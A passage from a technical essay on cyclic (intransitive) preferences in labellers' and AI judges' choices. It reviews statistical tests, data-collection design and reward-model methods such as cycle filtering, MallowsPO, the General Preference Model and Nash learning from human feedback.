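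They also repeated the experiment with 18 unselected people, using three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 datasets, 23 satisfied every inequality and only two, both from the same person, broke them significantly. In simulations, the test detected an average of 77% of random departures, so low power is unlikely to explain the result.

The experiment also provides a direct comparison between this test and cycle rates. Five gambles contain ten triads, so 20 rounds give 200 triads per dataset:

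| Participant and gambles | Cyclic triads | Cycle rate | Compatible with a mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, first cash set | 29 | 14.5% | No (p < 0.01) |
| 16, second cash set | 46 | 23.0% | No (p < 0.01) |
| 13, second cash set | 49 | 24.5% | Yes, perfect fit |
| 18, second cash set | 55 | 27.5% | Yes (p = 0.48) |

A threshold on the cycle rate would have misclassified these participants. Those with the most cycles chose each option about half the time on many pairs, which produces many cycles but is easy to explain with a mixture of rankings.

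### What the rates leave out

The triangle inequality can also miss cyclic preferences, because it uses only the overall rate for each pair and ignores which answers a person gave together. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines someone who judges three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the answers form one loop, and in the other 34 they form the opposite loop. Every round is cyclic, but the three rates add up to 1.98, which is under the limit of 2, so the triangle inequality holds.

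Birnbaum recommends analysing complete rounds and asking each question twice within a round to measure the error rate. His model assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a round and that each answer has its own independent chance of error. In an invented dataset of 200 rounds, the choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality even though 82 rounds were cyclic. His model fitted the data almost perfectly when it allowed cyclic preferences, but badly when it allowed only rankings.

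Regenwetter and colleagues disagree with Birnbaum mainly about independence. They assume that a person's answers in the same round are independent, and they placed other gambles between the questions to make this assumption more realistic. Birnbaum doubts that this works. If a labeller prefers short responses all morning and long ones all afternoon, the three answers in a triad will usually come from the same ranking. Independence is a safer assumption for a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation.

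Birnbaum nevertheless agrees that the evidence against transitive preferences in people is underwhelming. Ranyard and Taylor consider it stronger. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, they reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many individuals who violated the weak condition in the way that a model of their decision strategy predicted. Violations in a predictable direction are hard to explain as careless errors, but they could still come from a mixture of rankings, which can also favour one direction.

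These results suggest testing both the rates and the complete triads in reward-model data. Testing the rates can reveal preferences that no mixture of rankings explains, even when the cycle rate looks ordinary. If the rates look ordinary, the complete triads can still show that a person systematically contradicts themselves.

### Does a richer model predict better?

Another approach is to fit competing models and compare how well they predict held-out choices. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each comparison, their model selects one of the orderings at random, then determines the winner either by coin toss or according to that ordering's Bradley–Terry scores. They repeatedly hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden results. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest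 for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives of atoms, with little or no gain for jokes and city populations.

In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but became less accurate with five. The estimate of almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas is therefore one of the least certain. All the alternatives in the comparison also used a single ordering, so the results don't show whether a model with a genuinely cyclic preference would have predicted the choices even better.

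The researchers also fitted the mixture to human votes on the moral dilemmas, collected in a large online experiment called the Moral Machine, and found three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, prioritizes children and pregnant women, while the second, with 26%, prioritizes doctors, executives and other high-status people. The researchers did not report a transitivity test for the human votes, so we don't know whether the orderings reflect factions or whether a single noisy ranking could have explained the votes.

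Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, offer a model that can represent real cycles. It starts with a table of log-odds, one for each pair, and limits how complicated the whole table can be. They compared it with Bradley–Terry on professional matches in the computer game StarCraft II and in tennis, holding back 30% of the matches:

| Sport | Players | Bradley–Terry accuracy | Lee and Chen's accuracy |
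|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 1,958 | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| Tennis | 723 | 65.8% | 65.2% |

StarCraft II players can choose units that are strong against some opponents and weak against others, so it makes sense that a single score per player loses information. In tennis, the more flexible model was slightly less accurate. Lee and Chen estimate that 70% of sets of three StarCraft II players violate stochastic transitivity. Random win rates would violate it 75% of the time, so some of these violations may be estimation errors. The flexible model's better predictions on new StarCraft II matches are stronger evidence that a single score loses information.

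The paper does not test the model on labellers' choices. The model learns from players who each face many opponents, while a response in a preference dataset is usually compared with only a few others. It would suit comparing whole chatbots better than comparing three responses to one prompt.

### What to collect

These tests require at least three responses to each prompt and labellers' judgements on every pair, which most preference datasets lack. Five responses are better if the budget allows, because they make the triangle inequality more demanding and yield more triads per comparison (ten from ten comparisons, rather than one from three).

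Every answer needs a labeller ID, which can be just a code number. Some prompts should be judged in two ways, once with one person judging all the pairs and once with a different person judging each pair. The developer can then compare within-labeller and between-labeller triads without differences in prompt difficulty affecting the result. Assigning the pairs at random prevents one faction from judging all the comparisons of a particular kind.

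Labellers should see some pairs again later, with the sides reversed for a random half. Counting only trials from the same set of gambles, Regenwetter and colleagues never repeated a pair within five trials and never used the same gamble in two consecutive trials. They also mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember. Chatbot responses are more memorable than gambles, so a gap of several days is safer. Labellers should not be able to change earlier answers, because they could then remove contradictions.

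Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend that future studies let people report no preference. This avoids the loops that arise when people are forced to choose between equally good responses. The mixture approach can be extended to answers with ties.

Testing the rates for individual pairs requires far more judgements per pair than testing a cycle rate. Regenwetter and colleagues used 20 per pair, and *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used 15. Even 20 judgements leave a margin of error of almost 18 percentage points around a rate of 80%. A developer would need about 530 judgements to tell a rate of 75% from one of 80% on a single pair with 80% power. It therefore makes sense to collect many judgements per pair on a few prompts, and one complete set of comparisons per prompt on many prompts.

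### From repeat agreement to a comparison

With the second kind of data, the developer can build a null model from the repeated judgements and compare it with the observed cycle rate:

1. Calculate how often each labeller gives the same answer twice. If there are enough repeats, do this separately for close and distant pairs, using ratings from other people to decide which are which.
2. Convert the repeat agreement into an accuracy for each labeller.
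3. Give every prompt an arbitrary true ranking and simulate an answer for every comparison in the dataset. Keep the same labellers, pairs and missing comparisons.
4. Count the cyclic triads in the simulated data, separately for triads judged by one, two and three people.
5. Repeat the simulation 1,000 times. Each time, vary the repeat agreement within its margin of error.
6. Compare the observed rates with the middle 95% of the simulated ones.

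The developer should simulate the rate of cyclic triads under independent errors, Mallows noise and Bradley–Terry noise. If the observed rate is above the simulated range for all three, random error around a shared ranking is an unlikely explanation. If it is above the range for only one or two, the conclusion depends on how accuracy changes with the distance between items in the ranking, and collecting more triads will not resolve that. Measuring repeat agreement separately for close and distant pairs would help the developer choose between the noise models.

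A rate below the range may mean that labellers remembered their earlier choices within a triad or were tired when they answered the repeats.

An excess of cycles in the within-labeller triads suggests that individuals contradict themselves systematically or switch between rankings. If only the between-labeller triads show an excess, people probably disagree with each other. They may still disagree even if the between-labeller rate is within the range expected under Mallows noise.

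### How many triads?

Suppose repeat agreement is 66%, so independent errors should make 17% of triads cyclic, and the true cycle rate is 21%. With 300 independent triads, noise alone would produce anything from about 13% to 21%, so the developer could easily miss the difference. To detect it with 80% power at the 5% level, they need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.17 \times 0.83} + 0.84\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.79}}{0.21 - 0.17}\right)^2 \approx 730$$

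triads. The number grows quickly for smaller differences, and detecting a rate of 19% would take about 2,840.

This calculation treats the 17% as known, but it comes from a limited number of repeats and has its own margin of error. If the developer collects as many repeated pairs as triads, they need about 1,000 of each. Comparing within-labeller with between-labeller triads takes more data still, because both rates are estimates. Telling 17% from 21% would take about 1,500 triads of each kind.

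Triads are independent if each comes from a different prompt, but that would require 730 prompts and 2,190 comparisons. Five responses to one prompt give ten overlapping triads, which contain about as much information as seven independent ones if errors are independent and the cycle rate is 17%. In that case, around 100 prompts and 1,000 comparisons would be enough.

This saving assumes that all prompts are equally difficult. If some are much harder than others, triads from the same prompt will tend to be cyclic together, and 100 prompts will give a less precise estimate than the calculation suggests. The developer can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole prompts with replacement and checking how much the cycle rate varies. Resampling whole labellers in the same way shows whether a few careless people produce most of the cycles.

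## What should a reward-model builder do with the cycles?

A reward-model builder should average out or remove cycles that are noise, but removing cycles that reflect what people want loses information.

Suppose labellers share one ranking and get each comparison right with probability $p = 0.9$, with independent errors. Then 9% of triads are cyclic. Each cyclic triad contains one or two errors, and on average only $(1+p)/3$ of its choices, or 63%, are right. Dropping all the cyclic triads raises the share of correct choices from 90% to 92.6%.

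Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but three equal factions hold the rankings in Condorcet's pattern and a different person judges each pair. A third of triads are then cyclic, and eight in nine of these cycles run in the direction the majorities favour. Dropping the cyclic triads lowers the support for each majority preference from 66.7% to 55.6%, which makes a clear preference look almost like a tie.

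### Removing cycles before training

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues attribute cycles mainly to random error and remove them while a chatbot trains. The chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, and an AI judge compares every pair. The filter then works in three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, and no arrow for a tie.
2. Look for an order of the responses that agrees with as many arrows as possible, and delete the arrows that point the wrong way. The remaining arrows cannot form a cycle.
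3. Set each response's reward to its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows.

Finding the best order is NP-hard, so Liu and colleagues use a quick approximation. It puts undefeated responses at the front and winless ones at the back, then repeatedly picks the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses.

When the judge declares no ties, the order that contradicts the fewest choices is the one Kemeny's rule selects. It is also the most likely central ranking under the Mallows model. If $K$ people report the rankings $r_1, \dots, r_K$, a central ranking σ gives these reports the probability

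$$\frac{\phi^{\,d(r_1,\sigma)+\dots+d(r_K,\sigma)}}{Z^K}.$$

$Z$ is the same for every σ, so the probability is highest when the total distance is smallest. Liu and colleagues cite this result in support of their filter. Strictly, it doesn't apply to a judge that produces cycles, because a Mallows ranking never contains one. But the independent-error model leads to the same order, because each extra error also makes the judge's choices less likely under that model. The filter therefore has a sound basis if the responses have one true ranking and the judge's errors are independent.

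Even then, it cannot locate most errors in a small group. With four responses, a single error can affect any of six pairs:

- In three of them, the error swaps two neighbours. No cycle appears, and the filter keeps the error.
- In two, it reverses responses that are two places apart. This creates one cyclic triad, and deleting any of its three choices would break the loop.
- In the last, it reverses the best and worst responses. This creates two cyclic triads that share the wrong choice, so the filter can identify it.

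Larger groups of responses provide more evidence about which choices are errors. In simulations with groups of 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the choices that the filter removed were errors, compared with 20% of all choices. The simulated judges had one true ranking and made independent errors, so this result applies only if real cycles arise in the same way.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, with different ways of turning the judge's choices into rewards. They tested the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts:

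| Treatment of the judge's choices | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Use each response's win rate and leave cycles in | 51.6% |
| Break cycles by removing choices at random | 51.6% |
| Break cycles by reversing suspicious choices | 51.0% |
| Fit a score to all the choices by least squares | 52.5% |
| Keep the largest cycle-free set (approximately) | 52.9% |

Each score averages five training runs, and individual runs typically varied by about one point. The filter's lead over the win rate is therefore not quite significant (p ≈ 0.09), and its lead over the least-squares score could easily be chance. The filter's improvement over the win rate was clearer on MT-Bench, where the score for the first turn of a conversation rose from 7.58 to 8.06.

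When a prompt has no cycles, the filter deletes nothing, and wins minus losses differs from the win rate only in scale, which the training method standardises. Any gain over win rates should therefore come from the prompts with cycles. For this judge, 6.7% of prompts with four responses had cycles, though larger groups of responses would contain more.

These experiments don't test whether the cycles were noise. Liu and colleagues take the poor result for reversed choices as a sign that the judge was uncertain, but the difference is within the variation between runs. They also warn that preferences can be genuinely intransitive when responses excel in different ways, such as accuracy and creativity, in which case the filter may delete valid preferences. They suggest comparing several judges or checking whether the same kind of cycle recurs across prompts, but leave this to future work.

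Yu and colleagues used a similar filter to clean the training data for an AI judge, discarding almost a fifth of roughly 147,000 comparisons. The judge became much more consistent, with the share of responses involved in inconsistent preferences falling from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with human evaluators improved by only 0.6%. The first two percentages are not comparable with other cycle rates because they include some inconsistencies that involve ties.

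### Giving noisy prompts less weight

A developer can also keep every comparison and give less weight to prompts with noisier preferences. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, do this by adding the Mallows dispersion to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each response an implicit reward, based on how much more likely the response has become since training began. If $u$ is the difference between the two rewards, the model predicts the labeller's choice with probability $\sigma(u)$. One version of MallowsPO replaces this with

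$$\sigma\big(-2\ln\phi(x)\cdot u\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the dispersion for prompt $x$. At φ = 0.61 the multiplier is 1, which gives ordinary DPO. It is 3.2 at φ = 0.2 and 0.2 at φ = 0.9, so comparisons on very noisy prompts have little influence. A second version uses Mallows's own formula for the probability that a ranking puts one item above another. Both versions still give each response a single score, so neither can represent a cycle.

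The difficult part is estimating $\phi(x)$. Chen and colleagues use the language model's uncertainty about each next word, not disagreement between labellers. They treat a prompt as highly dispersed if the model spreads its probability over many words. In HH-RLHF, a question about the capital of Kentucky gets a low dispersion and one about how to get over a fear gets a high one. This seems sensible, but uncertainty about wording is not the same as disagreement about quality. Labellers might agree on which of two answers about fear is better, even though such advice can be phrased in many ways. The estimate also cannot separate careless labellers from factions.

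With GPT-4 as the judge, MallowsPO beat DPO in 51–58% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and in 53–61% on two datasets the model had not trained on. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports a win rate corrected for answer length. This rate rose from 42.6% to 43.1% when they added the dispersion to DPO, and from 50.0% to 51.9% when they added it to SimPO, a related method.

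The AlpacaEval result is hard to attribute to better handling of human disagreement, because the experiment's preference pairs came from a reward model that scored every response. The pairs therefore contained no cycles and no disagreement between labellers. Chen and colleagues leave open why their method outperforms DPO, and the gains don't show whether the variation in human preferences is random error.

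### Models that can represent a cycle

If labellers reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a single score loses information however well the developer fits it. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describes each response with several numbers. In the simplest version there are two, which define an arrow in a plane with length $L$ and angle $\theta$. The log-odds that labellers prefer response $i$ to response $j$ are

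$$s_{ij} = L_i L_j \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

A response beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. If A, B and C have arrows of length 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 70%. The model reproduces Bradley–Terry if each response has the coordinates $(r, 1)$, because the log-odds are then $r_i - r_j$.

On the four artificial datasets built from UltraFeedback, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of choices correctly, compared with 50–63% for Bradley–Terry. This confirms that the model can learn cycles, but the researchers created these cycles by switching criteria between pairs.

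They also describe two sets of UltraFeedback responses to argue that cycles can occur under fixed criteria. But they get the loops by supposing that different evaluators care about different qualities. In the first example, adding up each response's four ratings gives totals of 17, 14 and 13, which rank the responses without a cycle.

The model also improved accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. RewardBench compares one good response with one bad response to each prompt, so the test has no cycles, and representing them cannot explain the improvement. The model's extra flexibility may have helped.

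Chatbots trained with the General Preference Model won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained with Bradley–Terry, but they also wrote longer answers. After correction for length, their win rates were lower in all four settings by the third round of training. In one setting, the win rate was 37.7%, compared with 42.2% for Bradley–Terry.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, from May 2026, points out a weakness of the two-number version. No response can beat every member of a cycle, because their arrows would all have to lie within the same half-turn, and a cycle goes all the way round. Extra dimensions solve this for some cycles but not for all. The paper's hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score:

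$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part, calculated as in the General Preference Model. The cyclic part is bounded, so a response with a high enough score $r$ beats every member of any cycle.

The researchers tested this on artificial data in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. They too built the cycles by switching the UltraFeedback rating dimension between pairs, so no labeller produced a cycle. The hybrid identified the dominant response earlier in training than the General Preference Model and was more accurate by the end.

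They also compared the models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the best result for each type of model:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The General Preference Model had almost no advantage here, and the hybrid gained about a point. Small design changes made a similar difference. For example, removing a limit on the length of the arrows raised the accuracy of one Llama hybrid from 70.67% to 71.25%. The researchers emphasise the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers. With Llama, it got 76 of these 102 questions right (74.51%), one more than each of the other two models (73.53%).

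The size of the cyclic part doesn't measure how cyclic human preferences are. The cyclic part contributes to a response's overall ranking unless the arrows average to zero. They didn't in the trained model, and the researchers acknowledge that the cyclic part may have captured some ordinary differences in quality.

The hybrid's largest gain came from training chatbots. With a new training schedule, its win rate on Arena-Hard was 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the General Preference Model. But the schedule gave the cyclic part weights of only 0, 0.29 and 0.42 in the three rounds, compared with 2, 1.71 and 1.58 for the ordinary score. In a separate comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, this schedule reached 41.9%, equal weights 40.6%, and a schedule that emphasised the cyclic part first 38.7%. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should learn general quality before finer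 points of style. We would also expect these results if the cyclic part contributed little.

### When can one score represent a majority?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, without tied votes, one score per response can match every majority preference if and only if there are no majority cycles. Scores cannot match a cycle, because a response would have to score higher than itself. If there are no cycles, some response beats all the others, so we can give it the highest score, remove it and repeat with the rest.

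The score only has to order each pair correctly, so it can represent the majorities even where Bradley–Terry gets the rates wrong. The theorem concerns majority votes, so a dataset can meet the condition even if single judgements form many cyclic triads.

Liu and colleagues then show that the condition almost always fails when there are many responses. If at least three labellers rank $n$ responses uniformly at random, the probability of a majority cycle is at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that don't depend on the number of labellers. They prove a similar result for the Luce model, in which better responses tend to rank higher, assuming a limit on how much better one response can be than another. Under that limit, when there are many responses, some must be almost equal, and labellers order them nearly at random. The constants in this second result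 do depend on the number of labellers.

A shared ranking doesn't prevent cycles if only a few people judge very many responses. Three Mallows labellers with φ = 0.5 produce a majority cycle among three neighbouring responses 3.1% of the time. A list of 300 responses contains 100 separate groups of three neighbours. Since the orders within these groups are independent, the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1 - 0.969^{100}$, or about 96%.

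For a list of fixed length, adding labellers makes majority cycles disappear under Mallows noise but not under random rankings. A developer who wants to represent millions of users should therefore care about majorities in the whole population, where random error around a shared ranking creates practically no cycles. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail, but this applies to such a population only if its rankings are very close to random or its factions happen to produce a cycle.

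A single cycle also violates the theorem's condition, however small its practical effect. If 300 responses contain just one cyclic triad, a score can still order all but one of the 44,850 pairs correctly.

When majority cycles do matter, there may be no best response. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a chatbot to do well against any competing chatbot in pairwise comparisons. In Condorcet's example, the chatbot's best strategy is to give each of the three responses a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, this method settles on a single response exactly when one response beats every other in a majority vote.

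### Ask again before changing the model

On current evidence, a single score is the better default. The cyclic models' clearest successes are on artificial loops, and random error can produce roughly as many majority cycles as were found among the graphic designers. A richer model is most justified when responses involve real trade-offs and labellers repeat the same loop.

A developer can check whether a loop reflects a real preference or labelling error by putting the same three questions to the same labeller several days later. The same loop will reappear 7% of the time if the labeller has a ranking and answers each question correctly 90% of the time, compared with 73% if the labeller really has the cyclic preference and makes errors at the same rate. Loops that disappear are candidates for averaging or removal. If many loops persist, the developer can fit a cyclic model and test whether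 it predicts new human choices better than a single score does.

When the three choices came from different people, a persistent loop may reflect factions, and a cyclic model might not help. For example, if two factions of 70% and 30% have opposite preferences, a single score can represent the majority's order. The General Preference Model could also learn that each majority is 70%, but neither would show that the same 30% of people disagree every time. To serve both groups, the developer needs a separate reward for each and a way to tell which group a user belongs to.
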